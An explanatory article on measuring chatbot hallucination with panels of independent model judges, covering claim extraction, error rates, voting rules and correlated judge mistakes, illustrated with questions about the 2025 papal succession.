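# Using independent model judges to check conversations for hallucination

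## What the judges are asked to decide

Language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini sometimes produce statements that are false or unsupported by the information they were given. Researchers call this hallucination. A common way to measure it is to give the finished conversation to a second language model, called a judge, which returns a verdict on each factual statement the first model made. A panel is a group of judges, usually from different developers, whose verdicts on the same statement are combined.

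Judges also make mistakes, and an important one is marking true statements about recent events as fabricated. Suppose a user asks a chatbot with web search for news from the Vatican, and it correctly answers that Pope Leo XIV published an encyclical (a formal papal letter) last month called *Magnifica Humanitas*. The judge marks the statement "fabricated" because it has no search tool and its training data ends before Leo's election in May 2025.

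*AI goes to confession* recounts a real case very like this, in which the writer asked Google's Gemini to edit a draft about that encyclical. The reply began with corrections stating that as of 2026 Francis was the reigning pope, Cardinal Robert Prevost had not become pope, Leo XIV did not exist, and the encyclical was "not a real document". Gemini had the year right, but Prevost had become pope as Leo XIV. A judge that made the same mistake would mark several of a well-informed chatbot's correct statements as hallucinations, and the chatbot would score worse for having looked things up.

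### Why anyone uses a model for this

Human checking is slow and expensive. *Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization* (Qi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) says that annotation by hand takes domain experts a long time and depends on their agreeing. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) presents model judges as a potential alternative to human checking, with many open questions about their biases.

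Model judges are appealing because they can grade answers in large numbers. In *HalluLens*, a benchmark for hallucination, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) put 5,000 short questions to each of 13 models three times, and a Llama model graded the 195,000 answers. Judges can also be used in live products. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) consider systems that answer questions using contracts, regulations or technical standards, where a second model can check each answer before the user sees it.

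A judge's accuracy depends on the information it has. On the short questions in HalluLens, the judge had a reference answer, meaning one supplied to it as correct, and its hallucination verdicts were right 95.56% of the time. Long answers were harder to grade. The software had to break the text into separate statements and find Wikipedia passages relevant to each one, and its verdicts matched human annotators' verdicts in 76.8% of cases. The two tasks differ in several ways, so the reference answer may not account for the whole gap.

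### Three questions behind the word "hallucination"

People use "hallucination" for at least three different faults. A statement may be false, it may not follow from the documents and tool results in the conversation, or the speaker may have guessed it without any basis. A statement can have one of these faults without having the others.

Bang and colleagues use the Summer Olympics to show that an answer can be false and still match its source. A model whose training data stops in September 2023 will say that the latest Games took place in Tokyo in 2021. By the end of 2024 that answer is false, because Paris had hosted the Games that summer, but it is consistent with everything in the model's training data. The same can happen when a model is given a document stating that the 2024 Games took place on Mars and is asked where they took place according to the document. The faithful answer is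 "Mars", although it is false. Answering "Paris" would misreport the document, even though the Games did take place there.

Bang and colleagues use cases like these to separate factuality from hallucination. They define factuality as correctness against a source of truth outside the model, and hallucination as inconsistency with what the model had access to. A hallucination is intrinsic when the output conflicts with the text in the conversation or lacks support there, and extrinsic when the output is inconsistent with the training data. The Tokyo answer is not a hallucination under this definition. Two frequently cited surveys also count factual errors as hallucinations. Bang and colleagues object, partly because the remedies differ. A model that declines to answer when unsure hallucinates less but gains no knowledge, whereas documents supplied with the question add knowledge. At least some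 later work uses the narrower definition, including *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026).

Sims reports in *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong* that ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as the current pope after Leo had succeeded him. These answers misinform the user whichever label applies. An answer that only repeats old training data is a factuality error in the HalluLens sense. Copilot's error is harder to excuse because its answer gave the correct date of Francis's death while describing him as pope.

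The distinction matters to anyone building a judge because it determines which text the judge needs to see. But an outside judge cannot read another model's training data. HalluLens works around this by drawing questions from Wikipedia, on the assumption that the major models all trained on it, and by asking about invented animals and brands that no training data could contain. Neither method works for an ordinary conversation, so the judge has to rely on what the transcript shows about where a fact came from. A search may have returned it, the user may have supplied it, or it may have no visible origin.

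Judges should be asked separately whether the model had a basis for its answer, even when the answer is true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare models to students who guess on hard exam questions, and argue that training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. A judge that checks only for truth would pass a lucky guess, though the next guess of the same kind may be false. In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers cited non-existent cases, generated by ChatGPT, in a court filing. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) treats such inventions as the simplest failure. It proposes a stricter test of whether the cited source justifies the proposition, which even a real case with an accurate citation can fail.

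Judges mix these questions up as well. Qi and colleagues took correct news summaries and added a short description to some of them. For example, one summary mentioned a hospital in Belfast. Adding "a city of the United Kingdom" made a statement that was true but absent from the article, while adding "a city in America" made a false one. Judges then had to sort 1,336 summaries into clean, true but unsupported, and false. GPT-4o, working from the article and its own memory, scored 0.46, where 1 is perfect and random guessing scored 0.32. Retrieving outside evidence raised its score only to 0.50. The true but unsupported additions caused most of the difficulty, presumably because a judge that already knows a fact tends not to notice that the article lacks it. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and current judges may do better. Still, asking a judge whether a summary "contains hallucinations", without specifying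 whether that means unsupported or false claims, invites this confusion.

### Claims, evidence and verdicts

A claim is one statement from the conversation that a judge can check on its own. The Belfast summary contains at least two claims, that a woman is in custody at a hospital in Belfast and that Belfast is in the United Kingdom. Many claims also need a date. Shah and colleagues worked with internet standards, where new documents replace old ones. An answer that cites the old standard is correct if the question is about a day before the replacement and wrong if it is about a day after.

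Evidence is the text a judge receives for deciding a claim: documents, tool results, a reference answer or search results. The judge then returns one of three verdicts:

- **Supported:** the evidence backs the claim.
- **Contradicted:** the evidence conflicts with the claim.
- **Unverifiable:** the evidence does not settle the claim.

All three describe how the claim relates to the evidence, so they match the truth only as well as the evidence does. A judge given the Mars document should mark "Paris" as contradicted, even though the error is in the document.

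Parametric knowledge is the information a model can produce from its training without looking anything up. The knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data holds little or nothing. When the National Catholic Register looked into why some chatbots had no information about Pope Leo, it gave cutoffs of early 2024 for DeepSeek, June 2024 for GPT-4 and January 2025 for Claude, all before his election. A model released after an event can also have no record of it, because developers gather training data before a release, often many months before. The Register was therefore wrong to infer from GPT-5's release in August 2025, after the election, that the model would have information about him.

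Training cutoffs directly affect judging. *RealFactBench* (2025), which tests models as fact-checkers, found that they performed significantly worse on claims from after the cutoff. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,995 true claims about events too recent for any of their seven models. They kept only claims that models got wrong without evidence, so the figure shows that such errors are easy to collect but doesn't measure how often they occur.

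Grounding means requiring a judge to base its verdict on evidence it can point to rather than on its memory. In one example from *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), the judge Qwen3-14B, working from memory, accepted the claim that the flag of Chad is a single solid green rectangle. When given search results, it attributed the green flag to Libya and reversed its verdict.

A judge without evidence can still label what it is relying on. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), an evaluator model ruled on 800 false claims about eight events it had no reliable knowledge of. It had to name a basis for each verdict: specific recall, general knowledge, resemblance to a known conspiracy theory, or none. For four of the events, including the Paris Olympics, it chose "no basis" on 55 to 63% of claims. For the 2024 World Economic Forum, a subject with a long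 history of conspiracy stories, the share was 17%. These self-reports are weak evidence of what the model relied on, because nobody checked them against its training data.

### Counting a judge's mistakes

A judge flags a claim by returning "contradicted". Each claim is either true or false, and the judge either flags it or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. The numbers below are invented and describe a conversation with 100 claims, 90 of which are true.

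| | 90 true claims | 10 false claims |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge flags the claim** | 9 false alarms | 8 detections |
| **Judge does not flag it** | 81 correct passes | 2 misses |

The detection rate, which papers usually call recall, is the share of false claims that the judge flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. The false alarm rate, usually called the false positive rate, is the share of true claims that the judge flags, here 9 out of 90, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are false, here 8 out of 17, or 47%. More than half of the flags are wrong, even though the judge flags only one true claim in ten, because true claims outnumber false ones nine to one. Counting flags would put the chatbot's hallucination rate at 17%, when the real rate is 10%.

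An "unverifiable" verdict does not count as a flag in this table. The judge's coverage is the share of claims that receive one of the other two verdicts. HalluLens, by contrast, treats unverifiable answers to its short questions as hallucinations. That is reasonable there because every question has a known answer, but it would be harsh on a conversation about yesterday's news.

None of these figures means much alone, because a judge that flagged every older citation would score well on detection, as Shah and colleagues point out. In their pilot, one open model flagged nearly all of them, whatever date the question concerned. Chatbots also make the opposite error, accepting material they should flag. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put questions about circulating claims to Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT and recorded 39 major errors in five months. In one case, most of the models it asked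 accepted an AI-generated picture of a Ryanair cabin window as real.

Averages can also hide false alarms that cluster on certain topics. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) found that some models call legitimate entertainment reporting fake more often than legitimate hard news, in part because they treat claims about private lives as impossible to verify. Similarly, a judge whose false alarms cluster on recent events can look accurate on a mixed test set but be close to useless on this month's conversations.

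### The procedure in order

The person running the check first splits the conversation into claims, keeping the date and context each one needs. They choose a panel of judges and give each judge the claim and the evidence already in the conversation, such as the user's documents and the chatbot's tool results. If that evidence does not settle the claim, the judges search for more. Each judge labels the claim supported, contradicted or unverifiable and cites the passage behind its verdict. The panel examines a claim further when its members disagree. The person running the check then combines the verdicts to compute the hallucination rate and reports the unverifiable claims alongside it. Before relying on that rate, they test the same panel on claims they already know to be true or false, including recent ones, to measure how often it raises false alarms and how often it misses hallucinations.

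## Splitting a conversation into checkable claims

Suppose a chatbot makes 20 statements in a conversation and two are false. A judge that gives one verdict on the whole conversation can only call it hallucinated or clean. A verdict of "hallucinated" would be the same for a conversation with 15 false statements, while a verdict of "clean" would miss both errors. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the risk of missed errors as a reason for splitting, because surrounding correct content obscures an isolated error.

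A single sentence is also too large to judge as one claim. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had people check biographies written by ChatGPT. The sentences held an average of 4.4 pieces of information each, and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported information.

### Atomic facts and verifiable claims

FActScore, the method that Min and colleagues proposed, is the origin of much current practice. It breaks a text into atomic facts, which are short sentences that each convey one piece of information. It then checks each fact against a chosen source, Wikipedia in their tests, and computes

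score = facts the source supports ÷ all facts in the text.

A biography with 20 supported facts out of 30 scores 67%, whereas a strict single verdict on the whole biography would score it zero. ChatGPT averaged 58% on the biographies it wrote, excluding refusals. Every fact counts equally, and a model can raise its score by writing less.

Biographies consist almost entirely of facts, but chatbots also give advice, tell stories and make small talk. FActScore extracts claims from all of this and leaves pronouns as they are, so a judge may receive "His notable film credits include The Game" with no indication of who "his" refers to. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only verifiable claims. Each claim describes one event or state and includes the details, such as time or place, that a reader needs to identify it. The extractor processes one sentence at a time, with the user's question,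 up to three preceding sentences and one following sentence as context.

Song and colleagues compared VeriScore's claim lists with those of SAFE, an earlier extension of FActScore. Three raters preferred VeriScore's list in 334 of 360 judgments, although the instructions asked for the list with the least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore aims to produce. SAFE also split claims too finely, turning one remark about a Napoleonic museum into four overlapping claims, the first being "Longwood House is a place." *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore, running it with GPT-5.

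### Errors made while splitting

An extractor can misstate a claim, miss it or strip out context it needs. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, tested for all three errors on answers from Microsoft Copilot. About 99% of the claims VeriScore extracted followed from the text, but together they captured only 56% of the checkable details. Claimify, the researchers' own method, was equally faithful and captured 88%. Their stake in Claimify and their use of GPT-4o for most of the grading may have biased the results, but are unlikely to explain all of the 32-point gap.

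The choice of extractor also changes the number of claims. *WildClaims* (Joko, Amirshahi and colleagues, 2025) ran two extraction methods on the same 3,000 real ChatGPT conversations. The first produced 31,108 claims, about 10 per conversation, and the second, VeriScore's, produced 90,797, about 30 per conversation. If an average conversation contains three false claims and both methods find them, its hallucination rate is about 30% with the first method and 10% with the second. Rates are therefore comparable only when the same extractor produced the claims.

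Extracted claims are mostly faithful to their source. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 extracted claims and found one that misstated its source and 13 that could not be interpreted without the surrounding text. *VetScore* (2026) reports problems in 11 of 120 passages, and correcting them barely changed the scores. A smaller extractor did worse in *MedRAGChecker* (2026), over-splitting 12 of 50 answers. In 6% of cases it added a claim that the answer never made, which is more harmful because the chatbot is then marked down for something it did not say. Splitting too little can also cause errors. In some of the errors examined in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), the checker accepted a compound claim on evidence for only part of it.

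An extractor may also correct an error without anyone noticing. *DecMetrics* (2025) gives the example of a text that has an actor's birth date wrong. If the extractor writes the right date, the score comes out too high. An extractor could also introduce an error about recent events, since it is a language model with its own knowledge cutoff. One trained before May 2025 might change "Pope Leo" to "Pope Francis".

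The system in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* guards against such changes by copying claims word for word, but this also keeps unexplained pronouns. Claimify instead puts whatever it infers in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", so a judge can see which words the extractor added. Keeping the original sentence beside each claim serves the same purpose.

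How finely to split depends on the claim. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example that France, as of 2026, has 64.5 million people excluding its overseas departments. Shortening this to "France has a population of 64.5 million" drops the year and the exclusion, but if the statement is checked as a whole, an error in the year alone makes all of it count as wrong. The TriQua method attaches such details to the central fact and marks each one separately. On 157 biographies, this came slightly closer to human scores than marking each claim as a whole, with an average error of 0.08 instead of 0.09. On short claims that came with their evidence, however, checking the claim unsplit gave the best results overall, partly because a split claim was rejected if any one of its parts was.

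### A conversation with 20 claims

In the invented conversation below, a teacher asks a chatbot with web search to help her prepare a lesson on the papacy. The date is 20 November 2025. She asks about recent popes and how cardinals elect them, then says that Vatican City became independent in 1939 and asks for the latest news. The judges that will check the replies were trained on data up to January 2025.

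| Sentence in a reply | Claims it becomes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Francis, born in Buenos Aires in 1936, became pope in 2013. | (1) Pope Francis was born in Buenos Aires. (2) Pope Francis was born in 1936. (3) Francis became pope in 2013. | Older, true |
| Benedict XVI had resigned earlier that year. | (4) Benedict XVI resigned as pope in 2013. | Older, true |
| Before him, the last to do so was Gregory XII, in 1415. | (5) The last pope to resign before Benedict XVI was Gregory XII. (6) Gregory XII resigned as pope in 1415. | Older, true |
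| Francis was the first Jesuit pope and the first from the Americas. | (7) Francis was the first Jesuit pope. (8) Francis was the first pope from the Americas. | Older, true |
| His first encyclical, *Laudato si'*, came out in 2015. | (9) *Laudato si'* came out in 2015. (10) *Laudato si'* was Pope Francis's first encyclical. | 9 older, true; 10 false |
| Only cardinals under 80 can vote, in the Sistine Chapel, and the winner needs two-thirds. | (11) Only cardinals under 80 can vote for a pope. (12) Cardinals elect popes in the Sistine Chapel. (13) Electing a pope takes a two-thirds majority. | Older, true |
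| As you say, Vatican City became independent in 1939. | (14) Vatican City became independent in 1939. | False |
| Francis died on 21 April. | (15) Pope Francis died on 21 April 2025. | Newer, true |
| The current pope is Leo XIV, elected on 8 May. | (16) On 20 November 2025 the pope was Leo XIV. (17) Cardinals elected Leo XIV on 8 May 2025. | Newer, true |
| He is the first from the United States. | (18) Leo XIV is the first pope from the United States. | Newer, true |
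| Last month he published his first apostolic exhortation, *Dilexi te*. | (19) Leo XIV published his first apostolic exhortation in October 2025. (20) Leo XIV's first apostolic exhortation is called *Dilexi te*. | Newer, true |

Twelve claims are true and concern matters from before the judges' cutoff. Two are false, because Francis's first encyclical was *Lumen fidei*, in 2013, and Vatican City became independent in 1929. The other six are true but concern events after the cutoff. The chatbot also offers to write a quiz and gives its opinion that Leo seems a warm speaker, but neither yields a claim.

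### What is special to conversations

A judge that receives only "He is the first from the United States" can't check the claim, because "he" could be anyone. According to *BiCon-Gate* (2026), 42.1% of the claims in DialFact, a set of dialogues for testing fact-checkers, contain a pronoun. Software can replace pronouns with names, but it sometimes picks the wrong name. *BiCon-Gate* therefore accepts a rewrite only when the dialogue supports it and otherwise keeps the original. In *Enoki* (2026), replacing pronouns automatically improved hallucination detection on four datasets, by up to three points, and slightly worsened it on two.

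Some claims are not stated in a complete sentence. If the teacher asks whether Francis was a Jesuit and the chatbot answers "Yes", part of the claim is in her question. *Extracting triples from dialogues for conversational social agents* (2024) also describes this pattern. *TRILOGUE* (2026) adds that a checker may need the neighbouring turns for corrections and references to earlier turns.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) uses a five-step routine to extract claims. The model splits each sentence, replaces pronouns and incomplete names, and restores missing times, causes and comparisons. It then adds any other context the claim presupposes and checks that the result is concrete enough to verify.

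The meaning of words such as "latest", "current" and "last month" depends on the date of the reply, so the extractor needs that date. Claims 16 and 19 include it. Without it, a judge might check "the current pope" against the most recent pope in its training data, and "last month" would refer to a different month depending on when someone ran the check. Claimify discards the whole sentence if neither the question nor the context makes clear what a phrase like "next year" refers to. Chat logs usually have timestamps, so putting the date in the extraction prompt should prevent many of these sentences from being discarded.

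**Claims from the user.** The teacher's remark about 1939 is not the chatbot's hallucination, but it becomes claim 14 when the chatbot repeats it as fact. The extraction format in *CIG* (2026) records the speaker and turn of each claim, so a checker can count only the assistant's statements and still see where an error began.

**Corrections.** Suppose the teacher objects and the chatbot changes 1939 to 1929. The first statement still counts if the aim is to measure how often the chatbot asserts falsehoods, but not if the aim is to find out what the user believed at the end. The extractor should keep both statements and link them, without marking the later one as correct, because a chatbot can also withdraw a true claim when a user pushes back.

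**Repeated errors.** Suppose the chatbot repeats the false claim that *Laudato si'* was Francis's first encyclical in five later replies. Counting every repetition gives 7 false claims out of 25 (28%), while counting each distinct claim once gives 2 out of 20 (10%). The second figure is a better measure of how much the chatbot got wrong. Liu and colleagues found that removing duplicates brought their scores closer to human ones.

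New false claims built on an old error should still count, with a note of the claim they depend on. If the chatbot goes on to explain why Francis waited two years before writing an encyclical, each reason it invents is a further false claim. Such claims may be common in long chats, since *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) attributes a rise in hallucinations in later turns to early errors carrying forward.

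**Hedges, opinions and fiction.** An extractor should keep hedges in claims, because "the pope may visit" and "the pope will visit" need different evidence. It can skip pure opinion. Fiction needs more care because it often contains statements about the real world. In one conversation that Joko and colleagues reproduce, a user asked for a fake lawsuit set in Ontario, and ChatGPT cited a "Torture Act" that does not exist. Their automatic classifier found something worth checking in 41% or 58% of creative-writing replies, depending on the extractor. An extractor can skip invented characters and plot but should keep the laws, places and customs that the story presents as real.

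### HalluDetect

Several of these problems come up in *HalluDetect* (Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues, 2025), a system for checking multi-turn chats in which a chatbot advises Indian consumers on their legal rights. For each reply, the system retrieves twice as many legal documents as the chatbot used. A language model condenses the earlier conversation into a "memory", which keeps what the user said in full but reduces the chatbot's answers to their topics. The model then lists suspect sentences, gives each a severity from 1 to 5, drops those below 4 and merges repeats.

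In one chat about consumer courts in Tripura, the first pass flagged an office address, two phone numbers and the closing offer of help. The filter removed the offer, which had a severity of 1, and kept the rest. This suits a chatbot that uses many polite phrases, but it can also remove small factual errors before anyone counts them. The memory leaves out the details of earlier answers, so the checker may miss contradictions between the chatbot's answers.

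Anaokar and colleagues tested HalluDetect on 115 chats against two detectors designed for single answers.

| Detector | Precision | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| HalluDetect with GPT-4o mini | 54% | 94% |
| HalluDetect with Llama 3.1 | 55% | 81% |
| LettuceDetect | 31% | 97% |
| HHEM 2.1 | 28% | 98% |

HalluDetect was much more precise, though nearly half its flags were still wrong. Its reported detection rate may be too high. According to one passage in the paper, annotators used HalluDetect itself to find the hallucinations, while according to an appendix, legal experts labelled the chats. If the labelling started from HalluDetect's flags, hallucinations it missed were less likely to be counted. The annotators also had to mark any phone number missing from the documents as a hallucination, even if it was correct, so the figures measure whether the documents support a claim, not whether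 it is true.

HalluDetect lists only suspect sentences, so it can report the number of hallucinations per turn but not the share of claims that are false. Calculating that share also requires a list of the claims that passed.

Its treatment of the user's statements can be too strict or too lenient. It once flagged an email address that the user had supplied, because the legal documents did not contain it. But its prompt tells the checker that the conversation history never contains errors. Under that rule, claim 14 would probably pass unless a retrieved document gave the right year, because the teacher had said 1939 first. A safer rule is to accept what users say about their own affairs, such as an email address or what a shop told them, and to check what they say about public facts like any other claim.

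## Choosing a panel of judges and cross-examining a claim

Claim 10 in the teacher's conversation, that *Laudato si'* was Pope Francis's first encyclical, is false. If the chatbot picked up this error in training, another version of the same chatbot probably did too, so it would pass the claim if used as the judge.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using 14,042 multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models. They graded each model against a judge's answers instead of the correct ones, so a wrong answer counted as right whenever the judge made the same mistake. The judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, in some cases especially when the model came from the judge's own developer. They understated the accuracy of better models, because a judge can't credit a right answer to a question it gets wrong.

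Choosing a judge from another developer helps, but it does not guarantee different mistakes. One of Google's models and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that judges give higher marks to any model whose mistakes resemble their own. Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models without seeing a reference answer. Qwen2.5-72B marked Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B right 67% of the time, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). The link between similar mistakes and higher marks remained after Goel and colleagues allowed for differences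 in accuracy.

Their measure of similarity extends an older one, error consistency, which is easy to compute for any two models tested on the same claims:

similarity = (observed overlap − expected overlap) ÷ (1 − expected overlap)

The overlap is the share of claims on which both models are right or both are wrong. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would overlap on 82% of claims by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they overlap on 91%, their similarity is 0.5. A similarity of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means that they are right and wrong on exactly the same claims. A good judge has high accuracy and a low similarity to the chatbot it checks.

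### The first panels

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed a panel to counter the biases of a single judge. At the time, most evaluations used one large model, usually GPT-4. The panel consisted of three smaller models from different developers: Command R from Cohere, where the researchers worked, Claude 3 Haiku from Anthropic and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI. Each judge compared an answer with a reference answer and marked it correct or incorrect without seeing the other verdicts. The panel's verdict was the majority verdict. To compare chatbot replies on a five-point scale, the researchers averaged the scores, because three judges often failed to produce a majority.

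The table uses Cohen's kappa to show how closely each judge agreed with human annotators who marked the same answers. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Each of the three columns covers a different set of factual questions.

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
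| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets, but it barely beat its own best member on two of them and lost to Haiku on the third. Haiku was the best single judge on two sets and Command R on the other. The panel's main advantage is that it reduces the risk of relying on a weaker judge, since someone starting a new check doesn't know which model will be best.

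GPT-4's poor result shows that a strong model can be a poor judge. Verga and colleagues suspected that it was using background knowledge when it only had to compare an answer with the reference. Telling it not to "overthink" and to ignore the wider facts raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725. Relying on background knowledge could also lead a judge to reject a true claim that its evidence supports.

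At the time, the panel cost $1.25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) read and $4.25 per million written, compared with $10 and $30 for GPT-4 Turbo. It was seven to eight times cheaper because it used small models. A panel of three frontier models would cost about three times as much as one of them.

A panel reduces self-preference but doesn't remove it. On one set of harder questions, each model gave itself higher marks than the other judges did, even though the judges had reference answers. A vote from a judge in the chatbot's model family still counts, so it is better to leave that family out.

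Badshah and Sajjad (2024), in *Reference-Guided Verdict*, also found that the majority vote of three judges matched human verdicts more closely than single judges did in most comparisons. They used only 100 questions from each of three sets, and the judges again had reference answers. On TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, the panel marked 48% of Llama-3.1-70B's answers correct and the human majority marked 55%, so a panel can still make a chatbot look worse than it is.

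*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) applied a panel to a task closer to hallucination checking. A model answers a request using a long document, and the judges decide whether the document supports the answer. The first version averaged the scores of three judges, one each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, to limit the effect of a judge favouring models from its own family.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) presents the second version, which keeps the same requests and updates the judge models. It also compares judges and grading prompts on 320 test answers. The counts below follow from its scores if the larger group of answers is the supported one.

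| Judge and prompt | Unsupported answers flagged (of 68) | Supported answers flagged (of 252) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, old prompt | 20 | 29 |
| GPT-5, old prompt | 19 | 18 |
| GPT-5, new prompt | 46 | 69 |

Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 reduced false alarms but did not help the judge find more unsupported answers. Changing the prompt more than doubled the number the judge found but also almost quadrupled the false alarms. A panel's results therefore depend on the prompt as well as the models, and rewording the prompt can change them more than switching to a newer model does.

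### Combining the verdicts

Suppose three judges each give the wrong verdict on 20% of claims, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is wrong when exactly two judges are wrong or when all three are:

3 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.096 + 0.008 = 10.4%

If each judge is wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three judges is wrong 10.4% of the time, about half as often as one judge. The error rate falls to 5.8% with five judges and 2.0% with nine.

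A panel can flag a claim when a majority of judges flag it, when any judge does, or only when all of them do. The next table applies each rule to 100 claims, 90 true and 10 false, with judges that wrongly flag 20% of true claims and miss 20% of false ones.

| Rule | True claims flagged | False claims flagged | Precision | Measured hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 18.0 | 8.0 | 31% | 26% |
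| Any judge flags | 43.9 | 9.9 | 18% | 54% |
| Majority flags | 9.4 | 9.0 | 49% | 18% |
| All judges flag | 0.7 | 5.1 | 88% | 6% |

The any-flag rule finds nearly every false claim but also flags almost half of the true ones, so it suits a first pass that only selects claims for closer checking. Unanimity suits a public accusation, where a false alarm does the most harm, but it misses about half of the hallucinations. The majority rule lies between them, but half of its flags are still wrong, and the measured hallucination rate is nearly twice the true rate of 10%.

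A majority vote on each claim removes some of the judges' mistakes before they affect the hallucination rate, whereas averaging the judges' separate rates keeps those mistakes. If each of three judges' rates is 26%, the average is 26%, however little their mistakes overlap. Averaging the verdicts on a single claim is still useful, because a claim that two of three judges flagged deserves more suspicion than a claim that one judge flagged.

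The panel can also split three ways, with one vote each for supported, contradicted and unverifiable. That leaves no majority, so the panel should examine the claim further before it flags anything.

When judges give scores, a single misread score can also distort the average. Suppose three judges rate how well the evidence supports a claim, from 0 to 10. Two give 8 and 9. The third writes a sentence that mentions the year, and the software reads its score as 2026. The average is 681, while the median, or middle score, is 9.

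In *RoPoLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) prove that a single judge failing in this way can shift an average without limit, whatever the size of the panel. Milder failures are common in practice. When software could not read a judge's reply, it recorded a zero, which happened for up to 33% of replies from the smallest of their 13 judges on one multilingual benchmark. Across the whole panel, the rate of unreadable replies averaged 3.4% on that benchmark and 0.6% on another.

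Their remedy is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' scores. It extends the ordinary median to judges that score several qualities at once, and it tolerates failures in just under half of the panel. Acharya and colleagues tested it by corrupting up to half of the scores. When a faulty judge gave scores that were individually plausible but wrong in combination, the geometric median reduced error by about 19% compared with averaging. In a separate conference abstract, they claim improvements of ten to a thousand times for both this kind of fault and extreme scores. The extreme scores lay far outside the scale, so rejecting impossible values would stop many of them without a new voting rule. Averaging worked best when judges made only small errors in both directions.

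A yes-or-no vote limits the damage one judge can do, but the damage can still be large. Suppose one of the three judges flags every claim. The majority then flags a true claim whenever either of the other two makes a mistake, and the false alarm rate rises from 10.4% to 36%. A judge trained before Leo XIV's election could flag every claim about him. If two of the three judges lack the same information, the majority will reject those claims even when the third judge is right, as the next section discusses.

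### When judges make the same mistakes

The 10.4% figure holds only if judges make mistakes independently, and Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that their mistakes are far from independent. Kohli gave nine judges from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. This resembles choosing between supported, contradicted and unverifiable. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people.

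On 51 pairs, all nine judges were wrong at once, which would have happened on fewer than one pair if the judges were independent. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, compared with an estimated 94% for independent judges with the same individual weaknesses. Even when all nine judges gave the same label, that label was wrong about one time in eleven.

Kohli converts this into a number of effective votes, meaning the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as the panel:

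effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average error correlation)

The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always err together. Nine judges therefore amount to about 2.2 independent ones, and three judges to about 1.7. With this correlation, even a very large panel would not amount to more than 2.6 independent judges.

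How much shared mistakes change the earlier arithmetic depends on how they arise. In one simple model, the three judges act as a single judge on 39% of claims and independently on the rest. The majority is then wrong on 0.39 × 20% + 0.61 × 10.4% = 14.1% of claims. In a second, beta-binomial model, some claims are harder than others for every judge, and the majority is wrong on 17.4%. The panel still beats one judge at 20%, but it loses between two-fifths and three-quarters of the gain expected from independent judges. Under the first model, nine judges are wrong on 9.0% of claims instead of 2.0%, and a panel of any size is wrong on at least 7.8%.

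People disagree about many of Kohli's sentence pairs, so some of the "errors" are debatable, and the correlation may differ on plain factual claims. But he found similar figures on two other sets of sentences and on a task where judges chose the better of two replies. The methods he tried for giving better judges more weight closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even with access to the correct labels.

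His best single judge also did at least about as well as the panel on all three sets of sentences, and on one it scored 84.2% to the panel's 77.7%. Verga and colleagues got a better result from their panel, which narrowly beat their best single judge on two of three sets. He suggests this is because they compared the panel with the average judge, but they reported every judge separately. The different tasks are a more likely explanation, since judges are less likely to make the same mistakes when comparing an answer with a reference than when deciding what a sentence implies.

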